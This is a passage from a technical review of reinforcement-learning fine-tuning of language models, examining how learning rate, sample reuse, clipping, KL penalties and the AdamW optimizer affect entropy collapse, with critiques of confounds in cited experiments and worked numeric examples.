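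Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, used longer runs to test whether the learning rate changes only the speed of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and a batch size of 64. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁶, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300. They then lowered the rate to 10⁻⁷ and concluded that the new run "isn't simply 10x slower," because it surged around step 1,500, while the faster run had climbed evenly before it collapsed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 1,500 steps at the lower rate correspond to 150 at the higher rate, where the average response length tripled around step 100. The surge may be the same event, arriving somewhat late.

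Their learning-rate schedule is a better test. It keeps the rate at 10⁻⁶ until some time after response length surges, then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. Both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one reached a higher peak validation accuracy with this schedule than with a constant rate. If the decay had only slowed training along the same path, it could not have raised the peak.

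Zhang and colleagues add that the lower rate preserved more entropy. But the run with the schedule has also moved less far by any given step, so it would have higher entropy at that step even if the learning rate affected only how fast the policy changes. Their results rule out a speed-only effect for accuracy, but not for entropy.

The collapse may also have had a different cause from the sampling noise in the previous section's small models. One software system generated the responses and another computed the gradients, and rounding made their probabilities differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that this mismatch and the gradient noise grew together during training, and that smaller updates reduced the mismatch. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, where fixing numerical precision made entropy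 rise rapidly instead of collapsing. A learning-rate experiment in software with such a flaw may therefore measure how the rate interacts with the flaw.

### Collapses that more steps might explain

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes another collapse at a constant learning rate. The run trained Qwen-3 8B on mathematics using GRPO, again with a batch size of 64. It used QuanTA, an adapter that, like the better-known LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters. Training reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280. A cosine schedule, which raises the rate during the first tenth of training and then lowers it to 15 percent of its maximum, avoided the collapse.

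This schedule's average rate is about 57 percent of its maximum. If the learning rate only sets how fast the policy moves along its path, a run with the schedule would need about 490 steps to reach the point where the constant-rate run failed. A shorter run that avoided collapse would not show that the schedule had improved the path. The published comparison shows reward but not entropy, so readers can't tell from it whether the failed policy became repetitive or incoherent.

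*Frontier Learning* (2026) tests a wider range of rates but has the same weakness. It compares six rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ on a task called DICE, with 500 steps and one seed. For both training methods tested, 10⁻⁶ was the best rate or tied for best. Accuracy was worse at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and above, and fell to almost zero in some runs. But 500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁶ correspond to 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁶, and a run at the lower rate might also have collapsed by then. Final accuracy after a fixed number of steps therefore can't show whether a higher rate moves the policy along a worse path or just further along the same one.

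### Rates under a learned reward

Experiments with human preferences are closer to RLHF itself, and they complicate the expected link between higher learning rates and lower entropy. Çağatan and Akgün trained their Pythia summarizers with RLOO at several rates, mostly with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. At 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models soon began exploiting the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus, but both trained stably at 10⁻⁷. At the lower rate, even without the bonus, the smaller model's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries more often than they had before RLOO training.

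Entropy per token in the 1-billion-parameter model rose only in the runs that exploited the reward model, so the higher learning rate was associated with higher entropy, the opposite of Lian's result. These runs rewarded the policy for entropy, so we can't use them to predict how a KL-penalized run would behave. They do show that a learning rate can be too high without concentrating the policy.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at learning rates of both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, all three sizes trained stably at 10⁻⁶. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that the reward favored low entropy, also let the 1-billion-parameter model tolerate 10⁻⁶ at two of the six coefficients tried. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve stably at any coefficient. A safe learning rate depends on the objective and the model.

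The lower rate could have been stable because the policy changed more slowly. All runs lasted about one pass through the dataset, and the learning rate fell linearly to zero. With that schedule, the sum of the learning rates over an entire run at 10⁻⁷ equals the sum over the first 5 percent of a run at 10⁻⁶. The slower run may therefore have ended before reaching the region where the faster one failed. Running it ten times as long or comparing the two runs at equal KL would test this.

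Çağatan and Akgün measured KL to the reference throughout training. In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models it grew roughly linearly without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was already exploiting the reward model at similar KL values. They also measured the KL between successive policies, which shows how far each update moved the policy's output. This stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, even though the learning rate was falling. A clip range as small as 0.0001 did not stop the growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

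The nominal learning rate is therefore a poor measure of how far an update moves the policy. Two runs with the same rate can take steps of very different sizes, and the steps can grow while the rate shrinks. The setup also used four passes over each batch of 64 in mini-batches of 16, or sixteen updates per batch, so its rate comparison includes the effects of sample reuse.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger sweep in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, covering seventeen algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarization and on a helpfulness and harmlessness task. Most runs used a learned reward model, but one set of summarization runs used a rule-based reward computed from word overlap and length. For each algorithm, they tested every combination of three learning rates (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵), three KL-penalty weights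 and the chosen values of one algorithm-specific setting.

Low learning rates usually performed best. Among the best settings listed for 48 combinations of algorithm and task, covering sixteen algorithms, the rate is 10⁻⁷ in 33 and never 10⁻⁵. Nine combinations use 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not one of the three rates named in the description of the sweep. Spangher and colleagues suggest that small steps keep the model from shifting too quickly. They also saw high-reward runs collapse into repeated identical outputs, but they do not publish KL or diversity for each rate. They selected the best runs by reward and word overlap with reference summaries, so their preference for low rates is based on performance and may or may not hold for variety.

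| Study | Model and reward | Rates compared | Length and seeds | Entropy | Excludes a mere change of speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian | Qwen2.5 1.5B, verifiable | 10⁻⁶ and a higher rate | 520 steps, no repeated seeds reported | Against steps | No |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, verifiable | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 steps, one seed | Final values for two rates | Probably for accuracy, at the highest rate |
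| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B, verifiable | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and a decaying rate | At least 1,500 steps at 10⁻⁷ | Compared during training, not at equal KL | For accuracy, with the decaying rate |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Pythia 1B to 6.9B, learned | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | About one pass through the data, one seed | Against steps, with KL plotted separately | No |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, learned and rule-based | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | More than 3,500 runs in total | Not published by rate | No |

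### Equal accuracy does not settle it

Comparing runs at equal accuracy stops controlling for differences in speed once accuracy levels off. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives an example from distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. With forward KL as the loss, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, a lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting of other tasks while accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. The smaller steps may have helped in themselves, or both runs may have reached the same plateau and the faster one kept changing after its accuracy stopped rising. In reinforcement learning, entropy could likewise keep falling after accuracy levels off, so the comparison has to include KL.

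Relying on single seeds is a further weakness. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny language models on puzzles in which the right move after repeated failures was to switch tools. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn to switch and the other not. In such a task, comparing two learning rates with one run each could show a large difference by chance alone.

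Across 910 runs with altered settings, the expected number of groups of attempts in which the new action succeeds at least once still predicted which runs would learn. Changing the learning rate changed how many such groups a run needed, but not how useful the count was. This partly supports the speed-only reading, since a different rate mainly seems to change how much experience a run needs. But the experiments measured whether the model learned a skill, not how much variety it kept.

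### Batch size

In the two-response example of the previous section, noise spreads probability away from the optimum in proportion to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A language model experiment could test this by raising both together. None of the sweeps above does so, but Lian changed the number of responses sampled for each question in GRPO. Larger groups gave better accuracy and lower KL to the reference, as expected if they make updates less noisy. Most of the accuracy gain came between two and four responses.

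This result bears more directly on excess concentration than most of the learning-rate plots, but it does not show that the extra drift made the policy too concentrated. Group size also changes GRPO's baseline and the standard deviation it divides by, so the number of samples may be only part of the cause.

The stated batch size can also be misleading. Hou's batches contained 256 responses, but the software discarded groups in which every response earned the same reward, because they gave no gradient. The number of responses left fell from 184 to 144 over one run and rose from 112 to 168 over another. Gradient noise can therefore change during a run and between seeds even when the learning rate and stated batch size are fixed. An experimenter should record how many responses are left at every learning rate, especially since a run that learns faster may sooner produce groups in which every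 response is correct.

### The strength of the KL penalty

In the two-response example, the average excess KL falls as β rises, so a stronger penalty should make a high learning rate less harmful. The contrast that Çağatan and Akgün found at 10⁻⁶ agrees with this, since the penalty made that rate tolerable. But they used no other rate in their KL-penalized runs, so their experiment does not show whether a lower rate would have kept more variety under the same penalty.

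The penalty can also change entropy substantially by itself. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compares two runs of a small Gemma 4 model trained to write database queries. With no penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10. With β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell only to 0.20, and accuracy was about two points higher. In an experiment that changes both β and the learning rate, a difference this large could come from β rather than the learning rate. *Long-MDR* (2026) has a similar confound because its remedy for entropy collapse returns to an earlier checkpoint, then lowers the learning rate and strengthens the entropy bonus at the same time.

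Spangher and colleagues suggest that a run needs either small steps or a strong penalty, and that using both constrains it too much. They say the best penalty weights tended to be low, but their list of best settings hardly supports this, since the weights 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 appear 17, 16 and 15 times respectively. The preference for low learning rates is much clearer. Some algorithms may use the penalty differently, which could hide a relation within each algorithm.

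RLHF studies already plot reward against KL. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, with nearly parallel curves for different models. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots final reward against KL for PPO and a competing algorithm at different penalty strengths, and attributes most of the differences to noise. A learning-rate experiment could use the same axes and add entropy. The grid used by Spangher and colleagues already combines each of three learning rates with each of three penalties. Measuring reward, KL and entropy at several checkpoints of each run would show whether higher rates leave policies more concentrated at the same KL, and whether a stronger penalty reduces the difference.

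## Experiments that reuse each batch of samples

Generating responses usually takes much longer than computing updates from them, so developers have a reason to make several updates from each batch. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which 1,000 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model took 309 hours, with 223 spent on generation and only 27 on updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, going from one update per batch to four lengthened 1,000 steps only from 116 hours to 118. However, the extra updates may reduce the variety of the model's responses.

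### How samples become outdated

Repeated passes, mini-batches and asynchronous training can each cause a run to train on samples from an outdated policy. A run that makes repeated passes over a batch uses every response in more than one update. A run that splits the batch into mini-batches and makes one update from each uses every response only once, but every mini-batch after the first contains responses generated before the latest updates. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating responses while others update the model, so a response may already be several updates old when training first uses it.

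Repeated passes and splitting combine in a simple count:

updates per batch = (batch size / mini-batch size) × passes

Splitting a batch of 64 prompts into mini-batches of 16 and making two passes over it gives eight updates. This count does not measure how old the samples are in asynchronous training, where a run can make one update per batch and still use old samples. Returning to the same training problem later in the run does not reuse samples if the policy generates new responses to it.

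### Splitting and repetition in the same model

He and colleagues tested splitting and repetition on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards, a clip range of 0.2 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and included no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The baseline sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and made one update from the whole batch.

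| Prompts per batch | Prompts per update | Passes | Updates per batch | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 | Gradual decline |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 2 | Early collapse |
| 64 | 64 | 2 | 2 | Early collapse |
| 64 | 16 | 1 | 4 | Early collapse |
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 4 | Early collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 | No early collapse |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | No early collapse |
| 256 | 64 | 1 | 4 | Early collapse |

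In the four runs that made two or four updates from 64 prompts, entropy became very small within a few training steps. Test accuracy, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a programming benchmark, then no longer improved consistently. The baseline improved more slowly but reached a higher final accuracy.

Speed could explain part of this difference, since a run with four updates per batch makes four times as many updates by any given step. But the baseline's 2,700 steps contain as many updates as 675 steps of a four-update run. If the four-update runs had followed the baseline's path, only faster, they would have matched its best accuracy at some point, and their entropy would have fallen about four times as fast. A fourfold speed-up seems too small to turn a gradual decline into a collapse within a few steps.

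Splitting has the side effect of making each gradient noisier, because it averages over fewer responses. Repetition keeps the mini-batch at full size but counts the same sampling noise again. Both led to collapse, so neither side effect is necessary for it. Under both methods, later updates use samples from an older policy.

### Controls for the size of the update

The runs in the table with batches of 32 and 16 prompts test this directly. The control with batches of 16 prompts makes one update per batch, so it makes four updates from 64 prompts over four batches. The split run also makes four updates from 64 prompts, but samples them all in a single batch. Both use the same number of responses per update, and neither uses a response twice. The main difference is that the split run's second, third and fourth updates use responses generated before its first update. The control did not collapse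 early and eventually reached higher accuracy than the split run.

He et al. compare these runs by training step, but at a given step the control has made only a quarter as many updates as the split run. A fair comparison would match four steps of the control with one step of the split run. That probably would not change the conclusion, because they saw no premature collapse in the control at all.

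Another run with four updates per batch used a larger batch, to test whether more varied samples would prevent entropy collapse. The batch contained 256 prompts, split into mini-batches of 64, so each update used as many prompts as in the baseline. Entropy still collapsed, possibly sooner than with the smaller batch. This run again used each response only once, so the most likely cause is the age of the samples rather than their reuse.

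Sampling noise alone explains little here. When He and colleagues made one update per batch, increasing the batch from 16 to 64 prompts, or the group from 4 to 16 responses, did not significantly change entropy. The small models discussed earlier predict that noise should matter more with smaller batches, but at this learning rate any effect on entropy was apparently too small to see in runs of this length.

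Another run helps separate the effect of low entropy from the other effects of old samples. He and colleagues repeated the run that split 64 prompts into four mini-batches, this time with an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy fell below 0.2. The bonus prevented the collapse and raised test accuracy, although entropy became unstable. The loss of entropy therefore seems to have caused at least some of the poor accuracy, although the bonus could also have helped in other ways. These experiments give good evidence that old samples change the path of training. But the plots show entropy without the KL from the reference, so they cannot show how concentrated the policies were at equal KL.

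### The clipping range can reverse the effect

As discussed earlier, the importance ratio corrects for old samples, so repeated passes over an infinite batch would be harmless without clipping. Clipping is therefore a plausible cause of any harm from reuse, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests its effect.

One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Each batch contained 256 prompts with 16 responses each, and was split to give one, two or four updates. With the usual clip range of 0.2 on both sides, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster. When only the upper limit was raised, so that a token's probability ratio could reach 1.28, entropy rose during training, and more updates per batch made it rise faster.

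With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies, so changing the upper limit should not affect a single-update run. The reversal must therefore come from how clipping affects the later updates on each batch. The reversal also rules out speed as the whole explanation, because speeding up a fall in entropy cannot make entropy rise.

The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A ratio limit of 1.2 never stops a token that starts with a probability above 83 percent, because a 20 percent increase would take it past 100 percent. A token at 1 percent stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 1.2 percent. A small change in the clip range can make a large difference over a whole run. If a rare token reached its limit in ten successive batches, a limit of 1.2 would multiply its probability by about 6, and a limit of 1.28 would multiply it by about 12.

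The lower limit works in the opposite direction. It stops training from reducing a token's probability further once the ratio has fallen to 0.8, which protects rare tokens that appeared in wrong answers. When Jin and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.72, final entropy was 0.016, slightly below the 0.018 of the default run with four updates. Raising the limit to 0.88 gave a final entropy of 0.047.

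Removing both clipping limits left entropy at 0.067, compared with 0.118 for the run with one update per batch. The run without clipping also seems to have made four updates per batch. If so, removing the limits recovered about half of the lost entropy. The remaining gap may simply reflect that the single-update run made only a quarter as many updates.

He and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. In their split run with four updates, raising the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented early collapse and improved accuracy. At 1.28, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. Even at 1.25 and 1.265, entropy fell faster than with one update per batch. Reuse with the default clip range reduced entropy in both studies, but reuse does not reduce entropy in every setting.

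### Lower entropy without a consistent loss of pass@64

Jin and colleagues also measured pass@64 and repeated the one-, two- and four-update runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for runs with the default clip range.

| Model | Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy, percent | Pass@64, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
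| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 0.136 | 26.0 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 0.050 | 22.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 0.038 | 21.4 | 57.4 |

For Qwen, average accuracy barely changed while pass@64 fell by about three points, which suggests that the policy had stopped solving some problems. Given 64 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500, the model trained with four updates solved 30 fewer problems, so a few competition questions don't account for the whole fall.

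For Llama, pass@64 rose by almost four points even though entropy and average accuracy fell. Most of the rise came from AMC 2023, a small benchmark on which the model trained with four updates solved 35 of 40 problems, compared with 29 for the model trained with one. Pass@64 also rose on MATH500, from 87 to 91 percent.

Reusing each batch for more updates reduced the variety of word sequences in Llama's responses, and this measure followed entropy closely. This is consistent with the Llama result because a policy can repeat itself more while solving a wider range of problems. Faster learning on common problems may also have caused the single-update run to lose some of its rare successes.

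The columns may describe different checkpoints. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy and pass@64 at each run's best checkpoint, chosen with a validation benchmark (AIME 2025 for Qwen and MATH500 for Llama), but the entropy values appear to come from the final training step. If reuse makes a run peak earlier, much of its entropy loss may happen after the best checkpoint. Comparing pass@64 with entropy would then provide little evidence of how one affects the other.

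### More KL and less entropy do not settle the question

Hao and colleagues come closer to answering the equal-KL question because they recorded reward, KL and entropy together. In the comparison described earlier, the run with one update per batch had lower KL and higher entropy than the run that split each batch in two. Both runs started from the same reasoning model as the Skywork baseline and trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with 256 questions per batch and 16 responses to each.

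Training rewards were similar, though the split run was sometimes slightly ahead early on. The single-update run produced more varied answers on every benchmark tested. On MATH-500, its Self-BLEU score was 61.8, compared with 74.5 for the split run (lower means more varied). Within a response, about 16 percent of its five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 18 percent for the split run.

Its advantage in accuracy disappeared when the models could make many attempts. On AIME 2024, its pass@16 was 81.3 percent, against 80.0 for the split run. The split run was ahead on AIME 2025, and the two were almost equal on MATH-500 at eight attempts. These figures are averages over the last five checkpoints saved between steps 420 and 500, which reduces the effect of random variation between checkpoints but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

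A run can have both more KL and less entropy than another without being too concentrated. In the earlier four-response example with two correct answers, the optimum at 90 percent accuracy has a KL of 0.037 and an entropy of 0.733, while the optimum at perfect accuracy has a KL of 0.223 and an entropy of 0.377. Neither policy has any excess concentration, and the second differs only because it earns more reward.

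The split run made 1,000 updates and the single-update run made 500, so the split run may also have moved further along the same training trajectory. A test would be to train the single-update model longer, until its KL matches the split run's, and then compare their entropies. Hao and colleagues plot mathematical performance against KL, but for two single-update runs with different baselines.

The similar training rewards are evidence against the idea that the split run only moved further along the same path, since a run further along should normally get more reward. The split run had a higher KL for about the same reward, and its lower entropy suggests that the extra movement went toward concentrating the policy, as it would with excess sharpening. But the earlier caution about plateaus applies here too, since entropy could have kept falling after reward leveled off. The rewards could also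 differ by an amount that is hard to see on a noisy plot, which would justify some of the additional KL.

The two runs differed in more than the number of updates, because only the split run used clipping and an entropy bonus of 0.001. The bonus should have raised the split run's entropy, so the gap might have been larger without it. The default clip range probably lowered the run's entropy, as in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap came from old samples and how much from the rule used to correct for them.

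### How extra passes can help rare correct answers

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general link between reuse and concentration. The study used GRPO to train a language model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. With one pass per batch, training raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k.

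They traced this to what they call rank bias. For each theorem, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had made each correct proof more likely. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already common and almost never raised that of the rarest. Rare proofs matter most for pass@k when k is large. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts, raising that chance by 20 percent lifts pass@512 from 63 to 70 percent, whereas pass@512 is already near 100 percent for a theorem the model proves half the time.

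Extra passes can reduce the bias because clipping stops updates from common proofs before it stops those from rare ones. Suppose a policy gives a common correct proof a probability of 1/2, a rare correct proof 1/32, and a wrong proof the remaining 15/32. If a group of 32 samples matches these probabilities exactly, the common proof appears 16 times and the rare one once. The table follows the rare proof through three passes, using GRPO's advantages and a step size of 0.5 on the logits, and treating each proof as a single choice.

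| Passes over the batch | Rare proof with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | Rare proof without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| 1 | 3.08% | 3.08% |
| 2 | 3.15% | 2.89% |
| 3 | 3.21% | 2.65% |

In the first pass, the 16 copies of the common proof raise its logit far more than the single copy of the rare proof raises its own. The rare proof's probability therefore falls slightly, even though it earned a full reward. After this pass, the common proof's ratio is 1.23 and the wrong proof's is 0.76. Both are outside the clip range, so only the rare proof still contributes to the gradient, and the next two passes raise its probability. Without clipping, the common proof's probability would keep growing and reduce the rare proof's.

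This benefit requires the rare proof to be in the sample. A proof with a probability of 1/32 is absent from 36 percent of groups of 32. Extra passes over those groups cannot raise its probability, except through parameters it shares with other proofs. The example also has no tokens that are already nearly certain. As explained above, the upper limit cannot stop such tokens, so clipping may restrain common and rare responses less evenly when most of their tokens are predictable.

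The experiments are consistent with the mechanism. He, Fried and Welleck trained on 9,600 theorems with one, two or three passes per batch. Two and three passes improved pass@k over a wide range of k on 200 held-out theorems. The rank bias remained, but training also raised the probability of many rare proofs. The model generated more distinct proofs during training as the number of passes increased, until training became unstable at four passes. Variety still declined over time in these runs, but more slowly.

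The runs with extra passes also had a stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02. To separate the two changes, He, Fried and Welleck trained a control with the stronger penalty and a single pass. At large k, it matched the original model or improved on it only slightly, and it still failed to make the rarest proofs more likely. The extra passes therefore seem to have helped beyond the effect of the stronger penalty.

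During training, the run with two passes solved 8,008 of the theorems at least once in 32 attempts, and the default run solved 7,860. These published counts do not include the control, so the gain of 148 may come partly from the stronger penalty. The extra passes also made each step longer. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds and each pass took about 70, so a step took about 190 seconds with one pass and 330 with three.

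### Why the results may differ

The Skywork runs also used repeated passes, and they collapsed, so the difference between splitting and repetition cannot explain why extra passes preserved variety in the Lean experiments. The KL penalty is a better candidate, because the Lean runs with extra passes had a fairly strong one, while the experiments by Jin, Hao and the Skywork team had none. A penalty could keep small errors from accumulating across batches. Response lengths also differed greatly. Almost all the Lean proofs fit within 512 tokens, while the Skywork model could write up to about 16,000, which gives errors many more places to accumulate. He, Fried and Welleck caution that long reasoning may behave differently.

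Repeating the Lean experiment without a penalty, with one, two and three passes over each batch, would test the first explanation. If variety then fell as passes increased, reuse would be safe only when something else limited how much the policy changed. The four-answer simulations by Gao and colleagues fit this idea, since reuse shifted policies only modestly when the reward favored variety.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents for long tasks that involve writing and running code. They identify four causes of policy drift: reusing samples across updates, omitting a KL penalty, averaging the loss in a way that gives long responses too little weight, and giving rewards for partial progress that do not match success on the task. Any of the last three could change a policy's entropy or KL in an experiment meant to test reuse alone, so they are worth checking.

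Their training method addresses all four at once. Each update uses the whole batch in a single pass, and they confirmed in the training logs that the importance ratio stayed at 1. The method also adds a light KL penalty, counts every action token equally and rewards only complete success. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gained more than 50 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated applications. This shows that a run can succeed without reuse, but so many settings changed together that it's unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding reuse.

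As with learning rates, another possible confound is the number of groups that mix successes and failures and so produce a gradient. Pu and colleagues calculate that if an agent succeeds on a task 5 percent of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 34 percent chance of being mixed, and a group of 32 has an 81 percent chance. Sample reuse can change these chances by changing how quickly the agent improves.

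### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training inevitably uses some samples from older versions of the policy, but large projects have adopted it because it keeps their machines busy. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI built a system that sends new parameters to the generating machines while they are still generating responses, so the beginning and end of one response can come from different versions of the policy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a similar system in their ScaleRL training recipe, letting training run up to eight steps ahead of generation. They compared this with generating a large batch and splitting it into eight updates. Both approaches reached about the same final performance, but the asynchronous one used less computation to get there.

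These runs show that training can tolerate some old samples when the rest of the method accounts for them. ScaleRL, for example, limited importance ratios differently from PPO and GRPO. The way a run limits these ratios can reverse the effect of reuse on entropy, so a successful asynchronous run does not show that the same delay would be harmless with ordinary clipping. Both projects also used verifiable rewards, and a policy can lose variety and still reach good final accuracy.

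An earlier study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), used a setup closer to training on human preferences. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarize posts, and varied how old the samples were. Performance declined with older samples, but less so for larger policies. Online DPO, which learns from pairs of sampled responses ranked by the reward model, was the most robust to older samples of the algorithms they tested.

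They also varied the number of updates made on each batch of samples. For their smaller models, more updates gave a higher win rate after a given number of samples. But across model sizes, runs with more updates drifted further from the initial model to reach the same win rate. Higher KL at equal reward is one of the two signs of excess sharpening, and here it appeared with a learned reward instead of an automatic check. Entropy measurements at the same points would be needed to tell whether the extra drift narrowed the output or changed something else, such as style or length.

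## Experiments that change the optimizer

Developers usually use AdamW, a version of Adam, for both supervised training and reinforcement learning of language models. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning needs AdamW by training the same models with it and with three simpler optimizers. Each simpler optimizer leaves out part of AdamW, so comparing their update rules helps explain how AdamW might concentrate a policy.

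### From SGD to AdamW

Let g be the estimated policy gradient for one parameter θ, and let η be the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves θ in proportion to g. The update below has a positive sign because training raises the reward.

θ ← θ + ηg

SGD with momentum keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients and moves along that sum.

m ← μm + g

θ ← θ + ηm

With momentum μ = 0.9, a gradient counts in full in the first update, at 90 percent in the next, at 81 percent in the one after that, and so on. Its total effect is ten times what it would be under plain SGD, so the two optimizers can move the parameters by different amounts at the same learning rate.

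RMSProp drops the momentum and divides each gradient by its recent size.

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ + ηg / (√v + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and β₂ (unrelated to the KL weight β) is usually 0.999. AdamW uses both running averages. They start at zero, so it first corrects them for the number of updates t made so far.

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

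θ ← (1 − ηd)θ + ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

β₁ is usually 0.9, and the weight decay d shrinks every parameter slightly. Many implementations, like the version in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026), first clip the gradient by scaling all of it down if its overall length exceeds a limit.

### Shrinking the rewards a hundredfold

The earlier example with two equally rewarded responses shows the effect of the division. The policy starts at 50/50 and REINFORCE uses no baseline, so the gradient for the sampled response's logit is half the reward.

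| Reward of both responses | Gradient | SGD step, η = 0.1 | Adam's first step, η = 0.05, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0500000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0499999 |

Ten SGD steps reduce entropy by about 0.012 nats on average when the rewards are 1, and by about a millionth of a nat when they are 0.01. Adam without momentum reduces it by about 0.012 nats in both cases. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW makes training largely insensitive to reward scaling.

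With a KL penalty, the optimum depends on the reward divided by β, so shrinking only the rewards would also change the optimum. If β shrinks by the same factor, the optimum is unchanged. SGD then approaches it a hundred times more slowly, while Adam's speed hardly changes. The example doesn't apply to GRPO, whose advantages are already independent of the reward's scale.

A lemma in *CreditFilter* (2026) shows that, if clipping is inactive, multiplying every gradient in a run by k has the same effect on Adam's updates as dividing ε by k. Gradient scale therefore makes no difference when ε is negligible, but ε may not be negligible in language models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that AdamW's effective learning rate, η divided by √v + ε, was mostly between 1 and 10 in one run with η = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸. This implies typical gradient sizes of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. For a parameter at the lower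 end of that range, shrinking the gradients a hundredfold would cut Adam's step to a tenth of its size, because ε would then be larger than the gradient.

The choice of ε varies widely. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for pretraining. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI project on summarizing posts, uses 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model. If an RLHF run used 10⁻⁵ and had gradients near 10⁻⁷, ε would dominate the denominator, and AdamW would behave almost like SGD with an averaged gradient and a learning rate of η/ε. With the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that Huang and colleagues used at every stage, η/ε would be 0.3. This may not describe their PPO runs, because gradient sizes depend on the model and on how the software averages the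 loss. But the optimizers in two experiments may behave quite differently even if both are reported as Adam.

### Full-size steps on noisy gradients

Adam might over-concentrate a policy by taking full-size steps when gradients contain little information. Suppose a parameter's gradients average zero and have a typical size σ. After n updates at learning rate η, SGD moves the parameter about ησ√n from its starting point, while Adam moves it about η√n, whatever σ is. As a policy approaches the highest reward, the useful part of the gradient shrinks, so SGD slows down, while Adam can keep moving at the same pace. In the two-response example, where every movement is noise, Adam therefore keeps reducing entropy faster than SGD would when rewards are small.

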